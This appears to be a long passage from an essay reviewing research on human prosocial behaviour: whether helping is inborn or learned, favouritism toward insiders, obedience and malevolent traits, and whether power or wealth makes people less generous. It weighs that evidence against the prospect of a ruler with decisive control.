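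However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link. Each situation involved between 44 and 73 people, so a correlation had to be at least 0.23, and usually higher, to count as significant. The request to carry boxes was a particularly weak test because nearly everyone agreed. Any single act is also an unreliable sign of character, since a kind person may refuse to help because they are late for a train. Of the 26 earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez sort by outcome, seven found a link between games and field behaviour, five found none, and fourteen found some links but not others.

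The games are hard to test partly because researchers haven't agreed which real behaviour each one should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, note that researchers have linked the games to behaviours as different as fishing for shrimp, drinking beer and registering library books. A game's defenders can dismiss a failed prediction as irrelevant and easily find an analogy to explain a successful one. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla therefore surveyed experimental economists and reviewed published papers to list the settings where specialists expect the games to apply. Social and household life, charity and work were among the most common in leading journals. Until someone tests the games systematically against such a list, a generous choice in a dictator game is a poor reason to trust the person who made it with anything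 important.

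## Is prosociality inborn or learned?

Mencius thought children are born with the beginnings of kindness, and Xunzi thought they have to be trained into it. Adults in different societies treat strangers so differently that training must explain some of their behaviour. But biologists have also worked out several ways that natural selection can favour helping.

### How selection can favour helping

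A gene that makes its carriers help their relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry copies of it. This is kin selection. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that such helping spreads when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene through recent common descent. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. Suppose helping costs one offspring and gives the recipient three. Between siblings, rb is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping. Between cousins it is only 0.375, so selection does not. Between strangers r is close to zero, and hardly any benefit is large enough.

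Helping a stranger can still benefit the helper if the stranger returns the favour, which is called direct reciprocity. Suppose that whenever two people meet, each can help the other, that the helper loses c and the other gains b, and that the chance of meeting again is always w. If each helps for as long as the other does, each gains b − c per meeting over an expected 1/(1 − w) meetings. Someone who refuses from the start gains b once and then nothing. Helping is therefore the better choice when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to wb > c. If b is twice c, the chance of meeting again must be more than one half. In indirect reciprocity, other people who have heard about the good deed help the helper, and simple models replace w with the chance that a future partner knows the helper's reputation.

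Silk and House explain that altruism can evolve only if altruists direct their help to others who carry the same genes, and that kinship and past cooperation are cues to who carries them. They expect this kind of selection to make people favour relatives and reliable partners rather than be kind to everyone. It doesn't explain why someone would give to an anonymous stranger.

Some researchers therefore add culture to the explanation. Neighbouring groups can have different norms about things such as sharing meat or defending the village. People copy those around them and punish rule-breakers, so newcomers adopt the local norms and the groups stay different. Groups whose norms sustain cooperation tend to grow, defeat their rivals or attract imitators, which spreads their norms in a process called cultural group selection. This process can eventually influence genetic evolution too, because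 people who learn the rules quickly and dislike breaking them leave more offspring in a group that punishes rule-breakers.

### Adaptation or misfire?

Researchers who think kinship and reciprocity are enough to explain prosociality usually regard generosity in one-off games as a misfire of instincts formed in small groups, where generosity usually benefited the giver. Those who favor a cultural explanation think people share with strangers because they have learned a norm of doing so, and that following norms is itself an adaptation.

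An instinct that sometimes misfires may still be the best one to have, so the word "misfire" can be misleading. If being stingy towards someone you will meet again harms you ten times as much as wasting a gift on someone you won't, you do better on average by being generous whenever the chance of meeting again is above one in eleven.

The two views predict different things. If generosity is an instinct left over from small groups, faint signs of being watched should increase it, and it should be fairly similar wherever people grow up. In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, House, Silk and colleagues (2013) reason that if the cultural view is right, societies should differ most when helping requires a personal sacrifice, and the differences should emerge as children learn local norms.

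The evidence is mixed on whether faint cues of being watched make people more generous. Silk and House describe a university coffee room where people paid more for their drinks when the payment sign included a picture of eyes. But stylised eyes had no effect on how much players sent in an anonymous trust game. Transfers in that game doubled when players knew that partners would learn how much they had sent in earlier rounds. In another experiment, proposers in the ultimatum game made similar anonymous offers whether they sat alone or with other players, and offered more only when everyone in the room would hear the offer. Ultimatum offers are not an ideal test, because they partly reflect fear of rejection. Still, these players seem to have believed the promise of anonymity, which is some evidence against the misfire view.

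### Toddlers who help

One obvious way to look for a helping instinct is to study children who have learned few norms. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 children aged 18 months several chances to help a man they had just met. For example, he dropped a marker and reached for it without success, or bumped into a closed cabinet while carrying magazines. In control versions he didn't need help, for example because he had thrown the marker down on purpose. In six of the ten tasks, children did the helpful thing significantly more often when he needed help than in the control versions, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They got no reward or praise, and they usually acted before he looked at them.

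Three young chimpanzees raised by people also handed over objects that a familiar caretaker was reaching for, though they did not reliably help with other problems. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) later found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, with or without a reward, and helped unrelated chimpanzees get food. In other experiments, chimpanzees have often passed up chances to deliver food to each other. Still, the helping they do show suggests that some readiness to help is older than human norms.

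Parents may already have rewarded such helping, but Warneken and Tomasello reply that children of this age have received little verbal encouragement, and that the man and many of the tasks were new to them.

Another objection is that the few minutes of play that usually come before such experiments may make children more helpful. To test this, Cortes Barragan and Dweck (2014), in *Rethinking natural altruism*, had an adult either roll a ball back and forth with a child or play alongside the child with a separate ball, chatting in both cases. The adult then "accidentally" knocked something off a table. According to Medical Xpress' *Altruistic behavior may be governed more by relationships than instincts, psychologist finds* (2014), the study involved 34 one- and two-year-olds, and those who had shared a ball were three times as likely to pick the object up.

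Cortes Barragan and Dweck take this as evidence against natural altruism, but a few minutes of playing ball cannot have taught a child how to help. The game more likely triggered an existing readiness to help, or the separate play made children less willing. They may also have helped because they liked an adult who paid them attention, which is not quite reciprocity. The result is good evidence that toddlers don't help everyone equally, but weaker evidence that their helping is learned, since an inborn disposition shaped by reciprocity should also depend on how others behave.

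Some infants also share food without an immediate return. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, an adult begged for pieces of fruit and gave nothing back. Of the 23 infants who handed any over, 10 did so every time. The researchers accept that reciprocal experiences at home could still have contributed.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

Younger infants can't fetch things, so researchers study which characters they prefer. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When infants then chose between the helper and the hinderer, most picked the helper. Many people took this as a sign that moral judgment begins before language. According to *An Eye on Animacy and Intention*, critics argued in 2012 that infants might have been responding to physical features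 of the display.

Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success, so a collaboration called ManyBabies ran a much larger test, reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). It involved 1,018 infants at 37 laboratories on five continents. The final analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The helper was the choice of 49.3%. In a control version where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. The researchers, who included Hamlin, concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

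Michael Frank, another member of the project, discusses two main explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The first is that the original result and its successful replications were false positives or had some hidden flaw. The second is that infants do have the preference, but the new videos failed to bring it out, perhaps because they moved too fast. The project had many participants but tested only one set of videos. Frank thinks both explanations are still possible, though the second would mean that experts who set out to produce the effect did not know how.

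A much smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-old babies two looping animations side by side. On average, the babies spent 46 seconds watching one ball help another up a slope and 30 seconds watching one ball hinder another. Results were nearly the same in a second group, but each group had only 18 babies, all from one Italian hospital. The researchers say the babies may have been responding to the balls' coordinated movement, without any sense that helping is good.

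Even a reliable preference for helpers would not show that babies are inclined to help. A thief also prefers honest shopkeepers.

### Learning the local price of sharing

House and colleagues tested their predictions with 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, including Los Angeles, a Fijian island and Aka hunter-gatherers in central Africa. In one task, a child chose between keeping two pieces of food and giving one to another child. In another, the child got one piece either way and decided only whether the other child got one too.

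When children could share without giving anything up, they became more generous with age, and the societies differed little. When sharing meant giving up a piece of food, it became less common in all six societies as children approached middle childhood, which starts at around six. After that the societies diverged, as children began to behave more like local adults. Both predictions of the cultural view held. But the children sat face to face with someone they knew, so some may have shared because they hoped for something in return later.

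The two sides of inequality aversion seem to develop differently. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children in seven societies. By middle childhood, children in all seven objected to getting less than a peer, but children in only some objected to getting more. In the two-weight model, the negative α seems to develop everywhere, while the positive β depends more on where a child grows up.

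House, Kanngiesser and colleagues studied 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies to see whether norms cause such differences (*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, 2019). Adults shared more often if other people in their society thought sharing was right, even after the researchers accounted for each adult's own opinion. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight.

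Before choosing, children also watched a video of an adult from their area. In six of the societies, some heard that sharing was right, some that keeping both rewards was right, and some that either was fine. By the study's estimates, a child with a 40% chance of sharing after the neutral video would have about a 74% chance after the generous one and a 20% chance after the selfish one. Children's responses to the videos changed with age in similar ways in all six societies. Some children may just have been obeying an adult, and a single choice can't show whether the lesson lasted.

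Joan Silk, one of the researchers, said in ASU Now's *Choose the generous reward* (2019) that "we are prepared to learn how to be good". The results from the selfish video suggest that children are also prepared to learn to be selfish if an adult tells them it is right.

### Is cooperation the first impulse?

By adulthood, people may follow such norms without thinking. In 2012 David Rand and colleagues proposed that people who usually benefit from cooperating get into the habit and carry it into one-off games. If they stop to think, they realise that selfishness pays better there. On this theory, cooperation is intuitive because people have learned it, so evidence for the theory would not show that cooperation is inborn.

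Rand's team gave students $4 each in a four-player public goods game and told some to decide within ten seconds and the others to wait at least ten seconds. Those who decided quickly contributed about 15 percentage points more than those who waited. But this comparison left out the people who missed the time limit, about half of those told to hurry.

Leaving out participants who miss the time limit can create a difference where none exists. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and contribute 60% however long they have, and the rest decide slowly and contribute 45%. If the slow deciders miss the limit and the researchers drop them, the hurried group averages 60%. The delayed group still contains both kinds of people and averages 50%, so hurrying seems to add ten percentage points even though it has changed nobody's choice.

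Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. The hurried group contributed 10.4 points more when they counted only people who kept to the time limits, but 0.4 points less when they counted everyone. Counting everyone can hide a real effect, since two-thirds of the hurried group took too long, but the result gives no sign of one. A meta-analysis by Kvarven and Strømland (2020) found a small effect of intuition on cooperation, but it depended entirely on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. That instruction may change what people think the experimenter wants, as well as how they think.

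Cooperation could still be intuitive for some people. In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026), 652 people in Venice chose among three ways of dividing points between themselves and three others. The most generous choice earned them 18 euro cents less than the most selfish. The researchers had decision times for 525 of them. Among those who said they often try to see things from other people's point of view, slower choices were slightly less generous, by 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 3 for every ten seconds. People who seldom do this showed a slight opposite pattern, which could be chance.

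The researchers suggest that people in the first group notice at once how a choice affects others and think about their own loss later. But they only observed how long people took, and a slow decision may mean that someone was torn. They also added decision times to the analysis after registering their original plan. Feeling sympathy for others showed the opposite pattern from seeing their point of view, so empathy in general does not seem to make generosity quicker.

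A readiness to help with small things is probably inborn, since it appears before children could have been taught much and chimpanzees share some of it. Mencius was therefore roughly right about acts like fetching a dropped marker. The ability to pick up norms from adults is probably inborn too. How much people will give up for a stranger seems mostly learned, so Xunzi was roughly right about acts like giving away food. But learned generosity can last without enforcement, just as people remember their native language when nobody corrects their grammar.

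## Whom do people leave out, and when do they harm?

Parochialism, or treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, starts early. *Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Economic Games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which children of about three already favoured their own group. Six-year-olds divided things more equally, as long as the groups weren't competing. Many adults still favour their own group, so evidence that people are kind to those around them doesn't show that they care about everyone.

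### Compatriots and foreigners

Romano and colleagues tested this directly in the 42-nation prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier. They gave each of 18,411 people ten units of money, together worth about 25 minutes' wages. Any unit a player gave to a partner doubled in value. Each player made 12 choices, with partners from their own country, from another country, or of unknown nationality. In all 42 nations people gave more to compatriots than to the other partners, and the difference was statistically significant in 39.

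Players favoured compatriots by a small margin (0.22 standard deviations). The margin was about as large when choices stayed private as when players expected the researchers to publish them under a pseudonym, so a wish to look loyal probably doesn't explain it. But players also expected compatriots to give more, and may have favoured them partly in response.

Expectations matter less when the recipient has no say. Clemens, Orifici and colleagues, in *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, asked 6,182 people to divide tokens between themselves and a person from each of the 25 countries, and paid out one choice per participant in real money. Nearly 90% shared more with compatriots than with foreigners, according to the University of Cologne's *People like to share*. That figure includes anyone who favoured compatriots even slightly, so it is compatible with the small average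 gap in the prisoner's dilemma.

The participants shared more with foreigners from culturally similar countries and less with those from countries that had been in conflict with their own. Participants from rich countries shared more with people from poorer ones, so being poor can apparently make up for some of the disadvantage of being foreign. Overall, participants were most generous to Ghanaians and Kenyans and least generous to Americans and Chinese.

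Kind people may discriminate more than selfish ones. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, the odds of a prosocial choice were 4.57 times higher when the other person belonged to the participant's own group. At those odds, someone with a 50% chance of helping an outsider would help an insider about 82% of the time. The gap was larger among participants who scored as prosocial on a separate test, partly because someone who gives nothing to anybody can't favour their own group. Still, a kind person chosen for a position won't necessarily be impartial.

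### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

Someone can favour compatriots without wishing foreigners any harm. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, separate the two with a formula. In slightly simpler notation, it is

U = x + a·y + g·z

where x is a person's own payoff, y is the payoff of a member of their group and z is an outsider's. A universalist gives both the same weight, so g = a. If g is positive but smaller than a, the person favours insiders and still wishes outsiders well. If g is zero they are indifferent to outsiders, and if it is negative they will pay to make outsiders worse off.

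For someone with decisive control, the sign of g could matter more than its size because, as with β, even a tiny positive weight is enough to make them help when they give up very little by doing so. A ruler whose g is zero would sacrifice outsiders for a trivial gain. If g is negative, power makes it easier to hurt them.

Few people seem to put negative weight on the welfare of other groups. Böhm and colleagues collected 2,156 sets of choices from 1,121 people in Germany, the United States and Ethiopia. About half were universalist, and another 43% were "weakly parochial", which means favoring one's own group without giving anything up to hurt the other. About 6% fell outside the main categories.

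The Ethiopian participants were Nyangatom, who regularly fight neighbouring peoples. When they divided money between a fellow Nyangatom and a member of a hostile group, 100 of the 111 were weakly parochial. More than half of those living near the border had recently been involved in violence, compared with 16% of those living further away. Those near the border were more generous to other Nyangatom than those further away, but no more parochial.

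In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) gave 395 German football fans a choice between harming and sparing another group. Each fan belonged to a team of three and could keep €40 or use it to help the team, though the researchers actually paid only six of the fans. In one version, fans could help their team with or without taking money from another team, at the same cost to themselves. About 56% helped without harming anyone, and 23% chose the harmful option. But fans harmed teams that supported their own club about as often as they harmed bitter rivals, so the harm looks more like competitiveness than hatred.

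In another version, fans could help only their own team or, again at no extra cost, both teams. This time 35% helped only their own team, and 60% did so when the other team supported their club's fiercest rival. The researchers repeated the experiment with students who supported mainstream German parties. When the other team supported the NPD, a far-right party, 85% of the students who contributed anything refused to let the NPD supporters benefit. When contributors could either harm the NPD supporters or spare them, about half chose harm.

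The experiments therefore show favouritism more often than hostility. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of such games, reaches the same general conclusion. The difference is smaller when there is moral conflict. People are also much readier to withhold help than to do harm, but a ruler who withholds help can still harm those who depend on him or her for food or safety.

### How far does concern reach?

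*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how concern falls with social distance. It reports a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000 between two equally well-off people. They couldn't keep any of it, so selfishness played no part. In 55 of the countries, people favoured relatives more than friends, neighbours or people of their own religion or ethnicity. When they divided the money between a stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world, they gave the second stranger about $375 on average.

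Suppose each extra dollar matters less to a person the more they already have, so that the value of money rises with its logarithm. The best division then gives the insider a share of

a/(a + g)

and a split of $625 to $375 implies that g is 60% of a. That is a substantial weight on foreigners, but the average hides large differences. About 27% of respondents divided the money equally, while 6% always gave everything to the person closer to them. The measure is also purely relative. Someone who cares very little about either stranger could divide the money equally and count as a universalist.

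Asking some respondents what would be morally right, instead of what they would do, changed the average by only 0.6 percentage points. Many people evidently think they ought to favour their own, so a ruler who did the same might have a clear conscience.

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the term "moral circle" for the boundary around those whose welfare counts. People don't simply count others as in or out, so psychologists now usually measure degrees of concern, as *Moral expansiveness short form* explains. According to *The developmental origins of moral concern*, the typical adult's circle has family and friends at the centre, human outsiders further away, and animals and the natural environment near the edge, while villains get no concern at all.

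This order isn't fixed. Kirkland (2022) notes that some people value animals and ecosystems above human outsiders. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, American liberals were more likely than conservatives to include nonhumans, and each side thought its own allocation of moral concern was ideal. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), which covered 36 countries, found that moral circles tend to be smaller where people trust each other less and perceive more economic inequality.

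Some people have very wide circles of moral concern. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) found broader concern among 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 119 effective altruists than among 176 ordinary adults. The organ donors also scored higher than both other groups on one measure of group loyalty, so loyalty needn't rule out concern for strangers. In *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 301 Chinese adults, those who identified more with humanity distinguished less between people close to them and people at the fringes of that concern, but showed no more concern for those outside the moral boundary altogether.

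People treat animals worse than their words suggest. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and many live in crowded industrial farms. People who would never hurt a chicken themselves fund this by buying meat every week.

Future people do somewhat better, at least in a game that Oliver Hauser and colleagues published in 2014. Groups of five could each take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. If they took no more than half in total, the pool refilled for the next group. About two-thirds of players took ten or less, yet the pool nearly always ran out because a minority took much more. If four people take ten each and the fifth takes 20, the next group gets nothing. When players voted and the median vote bound everyone, the pool usually survived, though voting can't restrain someone who decides alone. Most of these players were willing to leave something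 for people who could never repay them, but they needed a rule to restrain the rest.

Animals and future people cannot return a favour, retaliate or complain to a court. A ruler with decisive control would put everybody else in a similar position, so how people treat these two groups is more relevant to unchecked power than how they treat a neighbour or a customer. The comparison is inexact because many people discount animals for having simpler minds, and a ruler wouldn't have that reason to discount human subjects. Babies can't retaliate either, and most parents look after them devotedly, but parents love their own children, and relatives and the law protect babies whose parents don't. A population under decisive control would have no such protectors.

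### Paying to destroy someone else's money

Some people go beyond indifference and will pay to make others poorer. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) had participants win money by betting, and gave some of them an arbitrary advantage. Participants could then destroy one another's winnings at a price of 2 to 25 cents per dollar. Most destroyed some of the others' winnings, and the richest players lost the most.

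The two-weight model suggests why. When someone is behind, destroying a dollar at a cost of c dollars changes U by −(1 − α)c − α, which is positive if

α < −c/(1 − c)

A person who is behind would pay 25 cents only if their α were below −1/3. The average α in experiments is −0.434, so an average person in that position would pay. Much of this destruction may therefore come from resentment of inequality, especially when others have done nothing to deserve their advantage.

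Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann (2011) removed this provocation by giving two players equal sums. Each could pay a small amount to destroy a larger amount of the other's money, and about a tenth did so. In another version, chance might also destroy the money, so victims couldn't tell whether the other player had harmed them. About a quarter of players then chose to destroy it, so the prospect of going undetected was enough for some people to do harm. Some may have feared that the other player would do the same to them, but destroying the other's money couldn't protect their own because both players chose simultaneously.

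Power to harm doesn't always lead to more harm. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues describe experiments by Fischer and colleagues in which antisocial punishment was common when all group members could punish each other, but rare when only one randomly chosen member could punish. One possible reason is that the sole punisher had no attacks to avenge. These experiments involved small fines in a laboratory, so the result may not apply to someone who controls a country.

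### Ordering people to hurt someone

People may also do harm because somebody tells them to. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks, but participants heard him protest. If they hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with set phrases. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

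Milgram's variations are at least as informative. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the end, and when two other "teachers" (also actors) refused to go on, a tenth did. When participants could choose the voltage, 38 of 40 never went beyond the point at which the learner first protested strongly, which suggests that most of them did not enjoy hurting people.

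Later researchers have mostly repeated only the first part of the experiment, for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped participants at 150 volts, after the learner had demanded to be let out, and found that 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 people went as far as the tenth switch. These replications show that people still comply at the start, but not how many would go on to 450 volts.

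Researchers disagree about why people comply. Milgram thought that people stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of the person in charge. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued because they believed in the scientific project. They point out that in Burger's replication, nobody continued after hearing the phrase most like an order, "You have no other choice, you must go on". Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archives, found that many participants had doubted whether the shocks were real, and that those who believed in them were more likely to stop. Her finding suggests that Milgram's 65% is too high an estimate of how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. But many who said they believed the shocks were real still continued.

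A person with decisive control takes orders from nobody, so we can learn little from Milgram's results about what such a person would want, though we can learn more about the people who would have to carry out a ruler's orders. If Haslam and Reicher are right, a cruel ruler with a convincing cause would find more willing helpers than one who could only give commands.

### How common are malevolent traits?

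Some people harm others without being provoked or told to. Psychopathy combines a lack of empathy and remorse with manipulative and often impulsive behaviour. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of the general adult population and put its prevalence at 4.5%. When they counted only studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which relies on a trained assessor, the figure fell to 1.2%. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so any percentage depends on the test and the cutoff researchers choose. A low score doesn't show that a person is kind, and many people who score highly never commit a serious crime.

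Sadists, people who take pleasure in others' suffering, are harder to count. The American Psychiatric Association listed sadistic personality disorder as a provisional diagnosis in 1987 and dropped it in 1994, and researchers have no agreed threshold for the milder "everyday" kind. Erin Buckels and colleagues (2013) had students choose among unpleasant tasks, including cleaning toilets, putting a hand in ice water, and killing insects in what looked like a grinder but left them unharmed. About a quarter chose to kill insects, and they scored higher on sadism than the others, though some may have chosen that task because they minded it least. In a second experiment, students could blast loud noise at an opponent who never retaliated. Those with high sadism scores were willing to do a boring task first to earn the chance.

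A prevalence of 1.2% would mean that about one adult in 83 counts as a psychopath, and 4.5% would mean about one in 22. These odds are for an adult chosen at random, so they may not apply to rulers, who are rarely chosen that way.

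## Does power make people less prosocial?

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". People who quote him may mean that power changes its holders for the worse, that it lets them act on wishes they already had, or that worse people are more likely to obtain it. If power only reveals character, we could solve the problem by choosing rulers carefully, but if it changes character, even a kind person may become less kind after gaining it. If worse people seek power, a ruler picked at random might do better than one who fought for the position.

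These claims are hard to separate by watching powerful people, since an official who takes bribes may have wanted the job for the bribes. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

### Making people feel powerful

Most experimenters give people only a feeling of power. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combines 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. In 66 of these results, participants remembered or imagined having power over someone. In 29, they had some control over resources or played a role such as a manager. In the rest, they saw words or pictures associated with power or held an expansive posture.

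On average, people who felt powerful were 0.08 standard deviations less prosocial than people who felt powerless, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied widely. Powerful participants were 0.75 standard deviations more prosocial when others could see what they did and 0.37 standard deviations less prosocial when nobody could, though the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

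Visibility may matter less than this pattern suggests. Only ten of the results involved visible acts, and four of these, including the three largest, seem to come from two samples counted twice, since a thesis and an article list groups of the same sizes with the same proportions of women. The other six average about 0.6, but they come from only two papers, and in five of them participants also heard how helping would benefit themselves. Several negative results in the published table also have confidence intervals containing only positive numbers, so some of the entries must be wrong. If the pattern does hold, it would be worrying for decisive control, because a ruler who doesn't need anyone's approval is in some ways like a person nobody can see.

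Most studies of power also have no neutral group. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared high power only with low power. If high-power participants give less than low-power participants in such a study, power may have made the first group stingy, or powerlessness may have made the second group eager to please.

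Tyler Sabey and colleagues' much larger meta-analysis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), covers 269,534 participants and supports the theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less restraint. In *Why power makes people bolder*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey says research links power both to helping others and to aggression and sexual harassment. He compares power to caffeine and concludes that it magnifies whatever is already in a person. The same pattern could also arise if power made everyone bolder, and some situations offered a chance to help while others offered a chance to exploit. To show that power reveals character, researchers would need to measure people's character before they gain power.

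Other studies separate power, which is control over what others get, from status, which is the respect others give. Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* that people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to help others or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their own reputation. In another of their studies, people who felt more powerful gave more in an anonymous dictator game, while those who felt more respected gave less. This suggests that some people behave badly to protect their standing, and that power may reduce their need to do so. However, in *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful*, low status made powerful people less helpful but had no such effect on people without power.

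The effect of power may also depend on culture. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) found that power was associated with more corruption among people with individualist values and less among people with collectivist values. However, their four studies had only 447 participants in total, and Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between Eastern and Western samples.

These experiments only weakly imitate ruling. A student who spends a few minutes remembering a time when they were in charge has no subordinates or flatterers, and knows that the experimenter is in control. If power changes people slowly, through years of being flattered and obeyed, these experiments would not detect the change.

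### Leaders who could rob their followers

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real power over other people's money. They made 162 Swiss business students leaders of one or three anonymous followers in the same room. Leaders could leave the payments alone, give up 10 points to make things more equal, or take an extra 50 points at a total cost to their followers of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180. These are the estimated percentages of leaders who chose to enrich themselves in one of these ways:

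| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| **One follower** | 39 | 59 |
| **Three followers** | 61 | 78 |

More power clearly led to more exploitation, but the leaders' characters need not have changed. Suppose a leader has a β of 0.34, about the laboratory average, and applies it to the followers' combined losses. Taking the 50 points is worth 0.66 × 50 − 0.34 × 60 = 12.6 to this leader, and taking the 150 points is worth 37.8. If feeling like a thief is as unpleasant as losing 20 points, the leader will refuse the smaller sum and take the larger one, so the power to take more reveals how large a gain is needed to overcome this leader's existing reluctance.

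Varying the number of followers creates a similar problem. When the leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost 20 each, so a leader with three followers may have felt that nobody was badly hurt.

In a second experiment, the students first said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% picked the option that enriched the leader at the followers' expense, and everyone heard this result. Then 168 of the students served as leaders for three stages of five rounds each. All began with one follower, but 72 received two more followers in the second stage and access to the most harmful option in the third.

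Among leaders who had not endorsed exploitation beforehand, 47% of those with little power never exploited anyone in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader would exploit followers in every round of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when followers were added, and then to 39% when the harmful option was added. Among leaders whose power stayed the same, it remained at about 14%. Most of the increase came with the bigger temptation of the harmful option, which again fits the explanation that leaders had more to gain but their character had not changed.

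Students who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire exploited their followers less at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them as their power grew. This is evidence against the version of "power reveals character" that says we can pick out honest people and trust them with any amount of power. However, Bendahan and colleagues also cite earlier research by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues in which power increased selfishness mainly among people who cared little about being moral. Perhaps an honesty questionnaire doesn't measure the trait that protects people from this effect.

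Power also had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone, even after the researchers accounted for sex. This result comes from 168 students, so it is a poor basis for choosing leaders. Mead (2018) suggests that power may corrupt by making people narcissistic, particularly by making them feel entitled to more.

A ruler with decisive control would have far more than four options, and could spread a loss over millions of people. Even if power did not change the ruler's character, it would therefore bring much larger temptations than any the ruler had resisted before.

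### Are rich people less kind?

Wealth, like power, makes people less dependent on others' help. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012) that upper-class people were more likely to break the law while driving and to make unethical decisions in the laboratory.

These findings have not held up well. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* (2023) reported two new versions of the driving studies, and neither found the link. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, recruited 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. In most of their samples, higher-class people were slightly less willing to deceive someone in an imagined negotiation. Higher-class people also tended to score higher on narcissism and a sense of entitlement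 in three of the four countries, so people who think highly of themselves don't necessarily treat others worse.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, deliberately misdelivered letters to rich and poor households in a Dutch city. Each semi-transparent envelope contained a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either cash or a bank card that only the grandson could use. Rich households forwarded 81% of the letters and poor households 38%. Some poor households may have kept the cash because they needed it, but they also forwarded fewer of the bank cards (48%, compared with 86%), which were worthless to them. Poor households forwarded fewer letters as the weeks passed after payday, and adjusting for this and for the distance to a mailbox reduced the gap for bank cards to 31 percentage points. At least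 part of the difference therefore probably comes from the strain of being short of money.

The largest meta-analysis, *Social class and prosociality* (2025) by Junhui Wu and colleagues, combined 471 studies with 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial (r = .065), with class accounting for about 0.4% of the variation in prosociality. The correlation was the same when others could see what people did, but only .016 when nobody could. This could mean that the rich are generous mainly for their reputation, but Wu says in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (2025) that only a few studies addressed the question. Batruch and colleagues found no such difference between public and private giving, and rich Dutch households returned the letters when nobody was watching.

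This evidence is relevant to Herd's hope that a ruler would be generous because generosity would cost so little. A thousand dollars matters much less to a millionaire than to a cleaner, so if the cost of giving were the main obstacle, the rich should be much more generous than the poor, but they seem to be only slightly more generous. However, the rich can still think of uses for their money, and none of them is as rich as Herd's ruler would be. They also have to obey the law, so their behaviour is better evidence about people who need little than about people nobody can punish.

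### Who reaches the top?

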